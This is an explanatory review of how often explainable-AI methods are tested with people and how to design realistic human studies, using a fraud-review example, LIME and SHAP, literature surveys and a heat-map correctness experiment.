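# Testing Explainable AI with People: Why It Is Rare and How to Make Laboratory Studies of Human-AI Teamwork Realistic

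## What it means to test an explanation with people

Explainable AI (XAI) is a family of methods that produce an account of a machine-learning model's output or behaviour for people to understand or use. People want these accounts because some models are too complex to understand by reading them directly. A random forest, for example, combines the outputs of many decision trees, and someone who read every tree would still struggle to say why one case scored high. Developers use XAI methods to look for faults in a model, and companies show explanations to employees who have to act on its output. Finding out whether the explanations help those employees requires observing people as they use them.

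*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) provides a good running example, the fraud desk of an online merchant. A random forest gives every purchase a risk score from 0 to 1000. The system automatically approves purchases under 500 (about 82% of them), rejects those above 617 (about 3%), and sends the rest to human analysts. An analyst sees the score, the addresses, the items, the device and the card's history, then approves the purchase, rejects it or escalates it to a senior colleague. The explanation is an extra panel on the analyst's screen. It lists the six features (input variables of the model) that moved the score most, in red if they pushed it towards fraud and in green if they pushed it away. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, built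 the panel for an earlier experiment at the same merchant. They ranked the 111 available features by the size of their contribution and translated the names and values into plain language.

### What LIME and SHAP compute

The panel is a feature attribution, which lists the inputs with a number for how far, and in which direction, each input moved this particular output. LIME and SHAP are two of the most common ways to get those numbers.

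Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which needs no access to the model's insides. For a given transaction $x$, the software makes thousands of altered copies, gets the model's score for each, gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and fits a simple weighted sum of a few features to those scores. Formally, it picks the simple model $g$ that minimises

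$$L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the original model, $\pi_x$ is the weighting by resemblance, $L$ is the mismatch between $g$ and $f$ in the neighbourhood of $x$, and $\Omega$ is a penalty for complexity. The weights in $g$ become the red and green entries.

SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), starts from the model's average prediction and divides the gap between that average and the present score among the features. A feature's contribution depends on which other features are already known. In an invented example, the average score is 200 and this purchase scores 560. Knowing only that the account is new raises the expected score to 300, and knowing only that the addresses don't match raises it to 350. If the new account comes first, it gets 100 points and the mismatch gets the remaining 260. In the opposite order,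 the mismatch gets 150 and the new account 210. SHAP averages over the orders, so the new account gets 155 and the mismatch 205, which add up to the 360-point gap. Lundberg and Lee prove that no other additive division satisfies three conditions together: the shares add up to the output, an absent feature gets nothing, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes to rely on it more.

SHAP is less settled in practice than the theorem implies. Exact values take a lot of computation, and common shortcuts assume that features are independent, which billing and shipping addresses are not. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that LIME's explanations are uncertain too, because it relies on sampling around the input. When Jesus and colleagues compared the lists for the same transactions, LIME and SHAP had only 41% of their features in common, or between two and three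 of the six. Analysts would have looked at rather different parts of the purchase depending on which list they saw.

### Post hoc explanations and readable models

LIME and SHAP are post hoc methods, which compute an explanation after the fact for a model that people cannot read. The alternative is a model that people can read by design, such as a short list of if-then rules. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for using readable models wherever the stakes are high. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score with more than 130 inputs that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. She reports that a three-rule model using only age and the number of past crimes predicts re-arrest as well as COMPAS does.

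Rudin argues that every post hoc explanation is wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model everywhere would be the model, and nobody would need the original. The user usually can't tell where the explanation is wrong. An explanation can also reproduce the model's outputs from different inputs. In the data Rudin has worked with, age and criminal history correlate with race, so a rule about race could mimic a risk score quite well even if the score never used race. She thinks the news organisation ProPublica made roughly this mistake when it fitted a linear model to COMPAS and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

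Her advice is sometimes impossible to follow. Jesus and colleagues were not allowed to change the merchant's model. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, also prefer readable models where feasible. But they add that nobody knows how to build large language models and many other modern systems that way, so post hoc methods are often the only option.

Models designed to be readable also need to be tested with people. Ribeiro and colleagues observe that no user can follow a linear model in which hundreds of features matter, even when every weight is visible. A rule list that seems obvious to its designer may not help a fraud analyst.

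### Faithfulness, understanding and better decisions

How to test an explanation depends on what is claimed about it. The weakest claim is that the panel is faithful, meaning that the six features it lists are what moved the forest's score. A researcher can test this without an analyst by altering those features and checking whether the score moves as far as the panel implies. Moshkovitz and colleagues describe several tests of this general kind and warn that a method can pass some and fail others, because the tests measure different things under one name.

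A claim that people understand the model from the panel has to be tested with people. They should be able to predict the score of a new purchase, or name a change that would bring it under 500. Their saying that they understand is weaker evidence, because they can be wrong about that.

Another claim, and the one that usually justifies the expense, is that analysts decide better with the panel, meaning that they let through less fraud, block fewer honest customers or work faster. Ideally they follow the model when it is right and override it when it is wrong, which researchers call appropriate reliance. Testing this claim requires comparing decisions made with the panel to decisions made with the score alone. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) distinguishes usability, which is how easily a group can use a tool, from effectiveness,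 which is a causal relation between using the tool and a desired outcome in a given context. A usability study can't establish effectiveness.

An explanation can satisfy one of these claims without satisfying the next. Moshkovitz and colleagues give the example of a heat map that correctly highlights a lesion the radiologist has already found on a mammogram, so it is faithful but changes nothing. An analyst who can predict the forest's score perfectly will also predict its mistakes, but may not recognise them as mistakes. Confidence is not a reliable measure of success either, because Amarasinghe and colleagues found that explanations made analysts surer of their decisions without improving those decisions. Moshkovitz and colleagues say that faithfulness may be unnecessary in some cases, when a user only needs to know whether to rely on a particular output.

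The original LIME paper shows how easily one claim can slide into another. In its opening illustration, a model predicts flu, and LIME marks sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The caption concludes that a doctor can now make an informed decision about whether to trust the prediction, which is a forecast about doctors. The paper does report experiments with people, in which non-experts picked the better of two classifiers and improved a faulty one, but neither task is much like diagnosing a patient.

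### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations into levels by who takes part and what they do, and most later work uses its names for these levels.

*Functionally grounded evaluation* uses a formal measure as a proxy for the quality of an explanation and involves no people. On the fraud desk, a researcher might compute how closely LIME's weighted sums reproduce the forest's scores on altered copies of a thousand purchases. This is cheap and anyone can repeat it. Doshi-Velez and Kim think it fits best once experiments with people have validated the measure, but they also allow it for immature methods and when human experiments would be unethical.

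In *human-grounded evaluation*, real people do a simplified task. The researcher recruits members of the public, shows them a purchase reduced to six features, and asks whether the forest scored it above 500. This exercise, called forward simulation, is a proxy task because it stands in for the real one. The correct answer is whatever the model produced, whether or not the purchase was fraudulent. Lay participants are easier to find and cheaper to hire than fraud analysts, and a simple task lets the researcher hold other factors constant.

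*Application-grounded evaluation* tests an explanation with its intended users on their real task. Professional analysts review real purchases, some with the panel and some without, and the researcher measures losses and time. Doshi-Velez and Kim also accept a shortened version of the task if domain experts perform it. They recommend a demanding baseline, an explanation written by a person. For the fraud desk, this could be a senior analyst's note on the case, and a panel that helps less than the note has not achieved much.

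Their rule is that "the claim of the research should match the type of the evaluation". A paper about a better way to optimise some agreed measure needs only a computational evaluation. A paper that promises to help fraud analysts should be tested with fraud analysts, or at least with people doing something close to fraud review. Most papers are evaluated without any people. The levels of evaluation don't correspond one to one with the claims, though. A researcher can test decisions, as opposed to understanding, with lay participants on a toy version of fraud review, but the finding is then about how lay people decide in that simplified task.

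### Kinds of validity

A study with real analysts can still mislead, and psychologists have names for the ways it can do so.

Internal validity is the degree to which a study shows that the explanation, and nothing else, caused the difference. If every analyst works without the panel on Monday and with it on Tuesday, any improvement could come from practice.

External validity is how well a study's result holds for other people, tasks and settings. An experiment at one merchant doesn't establish what would happen at a bank.

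Ecological validity is the part of external validity that concerns how well a study's setting, materials and responses match those of the situation it should inform. In the merchant's review band, about 15% of purchases are fraudulent. A study that raises the share to 50%, as Jesus and colleagues did, gives analysts a mix of cases unlike the one they know. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems*, think researchers use the term badly. The psychologist Egon Brunswik coined it for something much narrower, the correlation between a cue that reaches the senses and an object in the environment. People now mean something closer to what he called representative design, which involves sampling situations as carefully as participants. Holleman and colleagues object that a complaint about low ecological validity is meaningless until someone names the situation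 the study should resemble. For the fraud panel, that situation is this merchant's review band, with its usual mix of purchases and time pressure.

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what the researcher intends it to capture. Accuracy can misrepresent the quality of fraud review because it counts a missed $2,000 fraud and a blocked legitimate $10 purchase as one error each. At a 15% fraud rate, an analyst who approved everything would be 85% accurate. Amarasinghe and colleagues instead used the share of possible revenue that the merchant lost to wrong decisions.

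These conflict with one another, as in the case of the escalate button. Suppose analysts with the panel escalate fewer hard purchases than analysts without it. Comparing accuracy on the remaining purchases then means comparing two different sets of cases, and the group with the panel looks less accurate because it kept more of the hard ones. Removing the button improves internal validity, since everyone must approve or reject every purchase. But it also removes a choice that analysts make every day, so researchers can't measure whether the panel saves the senior analyst work. To keep the button, Amarasinghe and colleagues had to assume that the senior analyst would always decide correctly, and they added a time penalty for each escalation.

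Tightly controlled experiments can also fail to isolate the variable of interest. *Keep it real* recounts Brunswik's complaint that experiments built from a few hand-picked variables often have this problem and impose unnatural relations among the other variables. If a laboratory version of the fraud screen shows only the score and the six features, the panel becomes the participant's only source of facts about the purchase. Any benefit from the panel may then come from those facts, which a real analyst would have had anyway.

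### Advice and teamwork

In the examples so far, the analyst takes advice on one purchase at a time. Many studies say they study human-AI teaming, which should mean more than this. A human-AI team is one or more people and an AI system whose actions depend on each other in pursuit of a shared goal. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, reviewed 54 experiments that use the label and found that it covers very different teams, from one person and a face-recognition system controlling a door to two people and an AI photographing targets from the air. In 18 of the experiments, the human accepted or rejected an AI recommendation and made the final decision.

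Their review distinguishes a team from a tool by two properties, interdependence and life span. Interdependence takes four forms: members contribute separately without interacting (pooled), one waits for another to act (sequential), two go back and forth (reciprocal), or all work jointly at once (intensive). Life span matters because a team normally lasts beyond a single interaction. The fraud desk as described is sequential. The forest produces a score, the analyst decides, and her decision has no effect on the next score. It would be more like a team if the analyst could hand some cases back to the system, if the system changed what it sent her in response, and if the arrangement lasted for months, so that she learned which kinds of purchase the system gets wrong.

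When the system only gives advice, a researcher can treat each purchase as a separate trial and shuffle the order. In a team, what happens on the tenth purchase affects the eleventh, so the researcher has to compare whole sessions or whole teams, which takes many more hours of people's time. An adviser's explanation should help the analyst judge the current score, while a teammate's should also help her predict what the system will do next, and a study of isolated decisions gives her no chance to use those predictions.

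## How often explainable AI papers test their methods with people

Published estimates of the share of explainable AI papers that include a test with people range from 0.7% to more than 25%. These estimates conflict less than they seem to, because the reviewers searched different literatures and counted different things as a test. In every broad sample, most papers did not include a test with people.

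### Where the 0.7% comes from

Suh, Hurley and colleagues set out to cover the whole field and produced the lowest estimate, in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025). Earlier reviewers had read small samples. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg found no empirical testing in any of 23 papers from a 2017 workshop on explainable AI (XAI). Wells and Bednarz reported in 2021 that 17 of 25 papers on XAI for reinforcement learning had no user testing.

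They spent three months with a professional librarian building a search of Scopus, a database of research literature that includes preprints (papers posted before peer review). They looked for papers with "XAI" in the title or abstract, or with a word like "explainable", "interpretable" or "transparent" close to "AI" or "machine learning". After leaving out reviews, workshop papers and anything not in English, they had 18,254 papers from roughly the last decade.

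Because 18,254 papers were too many to read, the researchers kept only those whose title or abstract also had "human", "user" or a variant just before a word such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". This left 253 papers. Three people with a background in XAI scored each paper 1 if it included any human experiment on its proposed method and 0 if it did not. They dropped 16 papers as off topic, such as overviews of the field and philosophical arguments. Of the remaining 237, 128 scored 1 and 109 scored 0. The 128 papers with human experiments were 0.7% of the original 18,254.

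All 109 papers that scored 0 had a phrase like "human evaluation" or "user feedback" in the title or abstract. Some argued that their method was explainable by design and needed no experiment. Others trained a model on data from people or compared its output with labels people had already written. On the fraud desk, comparing with labels would mean checking whether the panel's six features match the ones a senior analyst had marked as important in old cases. A good match would be encouraging, but no analyst would have used the panel, so a 0 seems right. Eleven of the 253 papers cited Miller and colleagues' work on the missing tests, and five of those had no human test.

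The published numbers have small discrepancies, none of which changes the rounded 0.7%. Suh and colleagues give the share of on-topic papers with a human test as 54% in one place and 56% in another (128 out of 237 is 54%). Their counts of published papers and preprints add up to 18,233, which is 21 short of the total. A news item from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, gives 126 validated papers instead of 128.

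A more misleading claim by Suh and colleagues is that fewer than 8 of every 1,000 XAI papers that do not explicitly mention humans provide a human test. All 128 validated papers came from the group that did mention humans. Nobody read the papers that didn't, so the team has no figure for them.

### What the search would miss

The search terms don't include "user study", which is probably the most common name for this kind of experiment, or "participants", "survey" or "questionnaire". "Human" or "user" also has to come before the other term. An abstract that reads "we ran a user study with 12 fraud analysts, who reviewed purchases with and without explanations" has no matching phrase, so the paper would count as one without a human test.

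Some authors also leave the human test out of the abstract. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) allowed for this when screening papers by hand. It kept papers that never mentioned a user study if their results suggested that users had taken part, for example by reporting user satisfaction or preferences.

It is easy to work out how much the unread papers could matter. There are 18,001 of them. If a share $m$ of these did include a human test, the share for the whole collection would be

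$$p = \frac{128 + 18{,}001\,m}{18{,}254}$$

The published 0.7% is the value of $p$ when $m$ is zero. If one unread paper in a hundred had a human test, $p$ would be 1.7%. At one in twenty it would be 5.6%, and at one in ten it would be 10.6%. So $p$ depends almost entirely on the unread papers. Reading a random sample of them would narrow the estimate with fairly little work. If someone read 300 and found no human tests, then by a standard rule of thumb $m$ would be below about 1%, with 95% confidence.

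There is good evidence that $m$ is not zero. Rong, Seidel and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, searched nine venues over five years with terms that did include "user study". They analysed 97 papers that evaluated explanations with people, about three quarters of the 128 that Suh and colleagues found in all of Scopus over a decade. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, analysed 607 XAI papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh and colleagues found. If all 607 were among the 18,254, the share would be 3.3%, but this is only a rough indication because nobody has checked how far the two collections overlap.

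Suh and colleagues respond to this kind of objection by pointing out that even if their search undercounted by a factor of ten, only 7% of the papers would have a human test. This is a fair defence of their main point, since 7% is still low, but it doesn't show that 0.7% is an accurate estimate. It is safer to say that at least 0.7% of these papers include some test with people.

At least 128 papers tested their methods with people. The scorers gave a 1 for any human experiment on the method, however weak, so the number of papers with convincing evidence could well be smaller.

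The denominator also includes XAI papers that don't claim to help a user. Some scientists use explanations to discover how a physical or biological system works, and other experts can check the proposed principle directly. Suh and colleagues accept that such papers may not need a broader human test, but believe they are a small minority. They also tried removing about 6% of the full collection as off-topic, the rate they had found among the 253, and the result barely changed. That correction assumes that off-topic papers are equally common among the ones they didn't read, which is doubtful because a search for "transparent AI" will also return papers on policy and ethics that propose no method.

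### Counts from smaller and better-defined samples

Moshkovitz and colleagues avoided some of these problems by starting from three large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. They searched abstracts from 2023 and 2024 (their results also include ICLR 2025) for "explainable", "interpretable" and the matching nouns. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, then classified 617 of the papers as mainly about explainability. The team had the model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each, including whether the authors claimed to have run a user study with real people to evaluate the benefits of interpretability or explainability. The model answered yes to that question for 11% of the papers.

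The team checked the model by answering 25 randomly chosen questions themselves, and agreed with it on 22 (88%). This is a weak check, because the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%, and on average only one or two of the 25 questions would have been about user studies. User studies are also rare, so even a small error rate could distort the count. If the model wrongly answered yes for 5% of the papers without a user study, over 40% of its yes answers would be wrong.

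The real error is probably smaller than that, because it's usually easy to see whether a paper reports a user study. The share also varied little across the six conference editions, from 8.6% to 11.4%, although a model that made the same mistake everywhere would produce a stable number too. There is no sign of an increase over the period. At NeurIPS the share was 11.4% in 2023 and 11.1% in 2024, and at ICML it fell from 10.5% to 8.6%.

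Moshkovitz and colleagues asked the same questions about papers from two 2025 conferences in neighbouring fields, CVPR for computer vision and ACL for language processing. User studies appeared in 19% of the 79 CVPR papers they sampled and 20% of the 108 ACL papers. They add that user studies are more common at venues for human-computer interaction, which they didn't cover. Machine-learning conferences alone therefore understate how often XAI research as a whole includes user studies.

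An earlier review by Nauta and colleagues (2023) covered about 300 papers from leading AI and machine-learning conferences. According to Suh and colleagues' summary, about one in five of those papers included an evaluation with users, and one in three relied only on anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that look sensible. The difference between one in five and the newer sample's 11% could reflect a different mix of conferences, given the higher shares at CVPR and ACL, or a change in topics, as easily as a decline in user testing. About 19% of the 617 papers in the newer sample were on mechanistic interpretability, the reverse-engineering of a neural network's internal computations. Much of that work aims at scientific understanding and isn't presented as helping end users, so Moshkovitz and colleagues exempt it from their criticism. The share of user studies among papers that do promise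 to help end users may be higher than 11%, but nobody has published that number.

In computer security, the intended user is often easy to identify because many tools are for analysts who go through alerts all day. Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, a review of explainable machine learning for security, looked at more than 300 papers and chose 75 as representative. They report user studies in 14% of cases, with a median of 8 participants. It isn't clear whether the 14% refers to all 75 papers or only to the 58% that aim to assist users, so the number of studies could be about ten or about six. The selection also depended on the reviewers' judgement, and a different choice of 75 papers could easily have added or removed a few user studies.

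Nadeem and colleagues also found 17 papers that never specified who the explanation was for, and six more that didn't distinguish between the people who build the model and the people who use it. It's hard for researchers to test an explanation with its intended users if they haven't decided who those users are. Several teams used their own qualitative analysis in place of a user study, and Nadeem and colleagues warn that this makes it easy to show only the cases where the explanation worked.

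Testing with people appears more common in medicine. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues, 2026) searched two databases up to October 2025 and mapped 371 publications on cancer radiology. It found some validation of the explanations in 193 publications and no validation in the other 178. The most common kind was validation by experts or users, in 104 publications (28% of the total). Another 74 used mixed methods, and if all of those involved people, the share would rise to 48%.

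These percentages are higher partly because they include weaker forms of validation. Much of this validation is a plausibility check, in which a clinician looks at a heat map and judges whether the highlighted region makes medical sense. This can expose a model that relies on the wrong part of the scan. But the clinician doesn't use the heat map to make a diagnosis, so a good rating doesn't show that diagnoses improve. Few of the publications involved clinicians as active participants or used their feedback to check whether the explanations fitted how they make decisions. Only 45 of the 371 reported integrating the model into a decision support system.

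The table puts the counts side by side.

| Review | Papers covered | Years | What counted as a human test | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 XAI papers and preprints in Scopus | Last decade | Any human experiment on the method, if the title or abstract matched the search terms | 0.7% (a floor) |
| Suh and colleagues, on-topic papers that matched the terms | 237 | Last decade | Any human experiment on the method | 54% |
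| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR | 2023–2025 | A user study claimed by the authors, according to a language model | 11% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues, neighbouring conferences | 79 from CVPR, 108 from ACL | 2025 | Same | 19% and 20% |
| Nauta and colleagues | About 300 from AI and machine-learning conferences | Review published in 2023 | Evaluation with users | About 20% |
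| Nadeem and colleagues | 75 security papers, chosen as representative | Mostly 2014–2022 | A user study | 14% |
| Fotopoulos and colleagues | 371 on cancer imaging | Search run in October 2025 | Validation by experts or users, including plausibility checks | 28%, or up to 48% with mixed methods |

A reasonable estimate is that 10% to 20% of explainable AI papers at machine-learning conferences test their methods with people. The share for the field as a whole is much less certain. It is very likely above 0.7% and, judging by the 607 papers that Pičulin and colleagues collected, probably at least a few per cent. Suh told MIT Lincoln Laboratory that she had expected 30% to 40%, which is well above the share in any of the general samples.

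Practitioners rarely seem to test explanations with people in their own projects either. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 people who had used post hoc explanations in a recent project and asked how they had checked that the explanations were correct. Four had run a user study. Fifteen had compared the explanations with expert knowledge, and eight either had not checked or had assumed the explanations were right because they matched expectations. Yet 26 of the 34 said the method had helped them moderately or significantly. Most of the respondents worked in universities, so the survey is weak evidence about companies like the online merchant.

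### What the existing studies are like

A count of studies gives a careful experiment with fifty fraud analysts the same weight as a quick poll of three colleagues. Suh and colleagues criticized the studies in the 128 papers that had passed their test. Thirteen of the papers, about one in ten, did not give the number of participants, and three more gave only an approximate number. Many left out the participants' expertise, education or workplace, or their relationship to the authors. That relationship matters because a colleague may praise a method for reasons unrelated to its quality.

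Where authors described the participants, they were often college students, even for tools meant for doctors, pilots or security experts. Other teams found experts, but only two or three. A handful of experts can be very useful for finding flaws in a design, since a single analyst can notice that a feature name makes no sense. But so few can't show that the design works better than the alternative, because even if three analysts each chose between two versions of the panel by tossing a coin, all three would pick the new one an eighth of the time.

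Suh's team presented the results at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. A disability studies researcher there told them that developers often make a more extreme substitution, testing tools for blind people on blindfolded sighted people.

Researchers also often asked participants weak questions. Many of the 128 papers relied on questions like "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?" An analyst can answer yes because the panel looks tidy or because the person asking obviously built it, even if she couldn't predict the model's score or spot one of its errors. Other teams asked participants to choose between the new explanation and one that was clearly worse, with grammatical errors or logical flaws. Choosing the new one shows only that people prefer coherent text. On the fraud desk, this would be like testing the panel against a list of garbled feature names, when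 the merchant cares how it compares with the score alone.

Pičulin and colleagues found similar faults in a much larger set. Most of the user studies in their 607 papers lacked a comparison with a baseline, a discussion of limitations, enough detail to reproduce them, or placebo explanations (explanations with no useful content). Most also used participants and settings that bore little resemblance to the real ones. All of these papers come from the minority that ran a user study, and in Doshi-Velez and Kim's terms, such studies are usually human-grounded evaluations at best. The share of XAI papers with a good application-grounded evaluation must therefore be well below any of the percentages in the table.

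Poor reporting makes the results hard to combine. The survey *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) lists missing information on participants' age, gender and familiarity with AI, as well as unclear procedures and unspecified evaluation measures. Omitting familiarity with AI is probably the most damaging. If one team finds that a feature list helps people and another finds that it doesn't, the results may be compatible because the first team recruited data scientists and the second recruited shoppers. Readers can't know this unless both teams report whom they recruited. The survey recommends standard reporting guidelines, which would make such comparisons possible.

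Better reporting wouldn't fix a badly designed study, however. Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, describe how user studies became the gold standard before anyone had worked out clear guidelines for running them. Researchers now tend to reuse protocols from earlier papers, including questionable ones. A team that copies a published questionnaire gets through peer review more easily and can compare its results with the earlier paper's, but it also copies the questionnaire's flaws. Sokol and Vogt still consider user studies indispensable for judging whether an explanation is informative or usable, but they find the results so far confusing, hard to compare and often of doubtful ecological validity.

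## Why researchers leave the human test out

Most published accounts of why XAI papers lack human tests are researchers' guesses about their own field. The suggested causes are cost, scarce experts, ethics review, poor training in experiments, publication norms, and a belief that some explanations are obviously clear. Asking authors why they skipped the test, or examining conference records that include rejected papers, would give better evidence. The available evidence is mostly indirect, and it supports some of these causes much better than others.

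### Money, time and experts

Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest that machine-learning researchers avoid user studies because they are slower and more expensive, but call this anecdotal. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also mention cost and time in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, though their own study was fairly cheap. They paid 200 people on Prolific, an online recruitment platform, £3.00 each, or £600 before any platform fees. For *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) paid $12 an hour for a session with a median length of 18 minutes. They recruited 287 people, and 156 passed the comprehension checks. Paying all 287 at the median length would have cost about $1,000, plus small bonuses.

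These sums exclude the researchers' time, which probably costs more. Still, participants' pay is unlikely to stop a funded laboratory from running a study with lay people.

Nadeem and colleagues say that security analysts' time is expensive, so many researchers evaluate fidelity and efficiency instead. Baer and colleagues planned 200 sessions of 20 minutes each, or about 67 hours. On the fraud desk, analysts would spend those hours away from the queue, and the merchant may not have 200 analysts. The costs of expert studies are hard to compare because researchers often don't report participants' pay, according to *Evaluation of explainable AI by medical experts*. The scarcity of experts is a convincing reason for the lack of application-grounded tests, but it doesn't explain why so many papers have no human test at all.

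The evidence that ethics review discourages human testing is weaker. Baer and colleagues, Nofshin and colleagues, and Moshkovitz and colleagues (for their survey) all obtained approval from a review board, so even a harmless online task can involve a step that a purely computational paper usually avoids. We would need to know how long approval takes and how often teams drop a study because of it to tell whether this step deters researchers.

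### Not knowing how to test

Reviews of user studies suggest that XAI researchers lack training in experiments. Rong and colleagues found that the studies they reviewed drew on hardly any insights from the cognitive or social sciences. *Evaluation of explainable AI by medical experts* reports that few studies tested their results for statistical significance and that many asked participants imprecise questions. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) adds that many researchers make up their own evaluation methods because the field has no standard ones. But these reviews describe researchers who ran studies. Those who ran none may know less about experiments, or they may have had other reasons.

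Working with psychologists would help, but Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2023) write in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* that this is difficult because researchers can barely keep up with the XAI papers in their own discipline, and different disciplines use the same terms differently. Stumpf, Teso and Daly report on a 2025 seminar that worked on reusable experimental designs. These would give untrained researchers something better to copy than the questionable protocols now in circulation.

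The most direct evidence comes from Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey of 34 practitioners, 15 of whom (44.1%) said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. To check correctness, 13 had used sanity checks and 12 a quantitative metric, while four (11.8%) ran a user study. When asked why they had chosen their explanation method, 18 said it was easy to implement or well documented, and 10 said that rigorous research supported it. People who choose methods for convenience may also avoid user studies because they are rarely convenient.

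The survey results don't show how much this matters compared with other causes, because respondents weren't asked why they had skipped user studies. None of the seven difficulties in the published results concerns recruitment, participants' pay or ethics approval. Some respondents outside the 11.8% may also have tested usefulness with people and not mentioned it, because the question was about whether explanations were correct, which researchers can often check without people. Nine further respondents, who used only readable models, answered the same question. Some of them apparently took it to be about usefulness, and three reported user studies.

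### What gets published

In the same team's review of machine-learning conferences, 77% of the XAI papers proposed a new method as their main contribution. About 56% claimed to test faithfulness, roughly five times the share that claimed a user study. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) suggests that the publishing culture discourages large user studies of existing methods, especially methods that fail, because such papers contain nothing new. This is opinion, but it comes from researchers who had run user studies themselves and found it hard to improve people's performance. A team that spends months on a user study risks a disappointing result that is hard to publish.

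Reviewers' preferences are probably not the only reason researchers leave the human test out. Srinivas (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, describes a 2023 workshop that he and several colleagues organised to publicise practical uses of XAI. They asked for papers on applications but received few, so rejection by reviewers can't explain the shortage there. But researchers may have stopped doing this kind of work because the main conferences don't reward it. Counts of accepted papers can't settle this, since they look the same whether reviewers reject user studies or authors never write them up.

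A preference for new methods doesn't have to exclude human tests, either. At the vision conference CVPR, 77% of the sampled papers also proposed new methods, yet user studies were more common there than at the machine-learning conferences. This comparison is fragile because the CVPR percentages may be based on only 26 papers, not the 79 sampled. The published 19.2% for user studies matches 5 out of 26 but no whole number out of 79, and nearly all the other CVPR percentages also match whole numbers out of 26. The difference between the conferences may therefore reflect only a handful of papers. There is good evidence that the field concentrates on new methods, but much less evidence that this is why researchers leave people out of the evaluation.

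### Explanations that seem obviously clear

The best-documented cause is the belief that an explanation needs no test, because researchers express it in their own papers. Besides the papers that called their method explainable by design, Suh and colleagues found many that stated or implied that an explanation was intuitively obvious because it was short or in natural language. They don't say how many papers gave each reason. Some researchers may also have used these reasons to excuse leaving out a study they couldn't afford.

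The belief is often wrong. Sokol and Vogt cite research in which diagrams of decision trees, a standard example of a readable model, misled people into thinking that the feature at the top was the most important. Suh and colleagues cite a study in which domain experts greatly overestimated how well they understood methods they had helped to create. Short, plain text can be unclear too. On the fraud desk, an analyst who reads "address risk high" can't tell whether the two addresses differ or whether someone has used one of them for fraud before. Explanations written by generative models can also sound coherent without reflecting what the model did.

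### Whether a computed score can stand in for people

Researchers who leave people out usually report a computed score, most often for faithfulness, which Baer and colleagues call correctness. Such a score would be a good substitute if explanations with higher scores helped people more. Baer and colleagues describe earlier studies by Nguyen's and Colin's teams that found no clear link between these scores and people's performance on image tasks. But the explanations in those studies differed in appearance and complexity as well as in score, and people could often recognise the images without help.

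Baer and colleagues therefore designed an experiment in which only correctness varied. Participants saw a jagged line of 200 points with a heat map over it and had to predict whether an AI would label the line A or B. The researchers made each line by adding a random walk to a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) that covered 30 points at a random position. The random walk produced similar bumps elsewhere, so the peak or valley was hard to find by eye. A correct heat map showed where to look, but participants still had to work out that peaks meant A and valleys meant B.

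The researchers fixed the labels in advance instead of using a real AI, so they knew exactly which region determined each one. To make an explanation less correct, they shifted the highlighted region sideways until only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with the feature. They also added some noise so that the heat maps looked like the output of a real method, and kept the general appearance the same at every level of correctness.

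The 200 participants all had at least a bachelor's degree and lived in the UK or US. The researchers randomly assigned each to one level of correctness. Everyone practised on 20 lines, with feedback on the AI's answer after each one, and then predicted 20 more without feedback. Guessing would average 50%.

| Correctness of the heat map | Participants | Mean accuracy | Participants who could name the real pattern |
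|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

The researchers decided beforehand that a 10-percentage-point drop in accuracy, or two more errors in 20 trials, would be large enough to matter. Accuracy was 14.6 points lower at 70% heat map correctness than at 100%, and 16.5 points lower at 55%. Both drops were statistically significant. The 6.6-point drop from 100% to 85% was inconclusive, since its 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Accuracy did not drop significantly between 70% and 55%, and the data ruled out a drop of 10 points or more.

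Baer and colleagues interpret this as a threshold, somewhere between 70% and 100% correctness, below which further errors make little difference. But the results may have flattened out at the bottom because people were already doing only slightly better than guessing at 70%, so they had almost no room to get worse.

The averages also don't show how unevenly participants scored. With fully correct heat maps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 80% right, while many others stayed near chance. At 70% and 55% correctness, nobody got more than 75% right. So less correct explanations mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI. Only 12 of the 23 high scorers could name the pattern, while nine described a wrong one and two described none.

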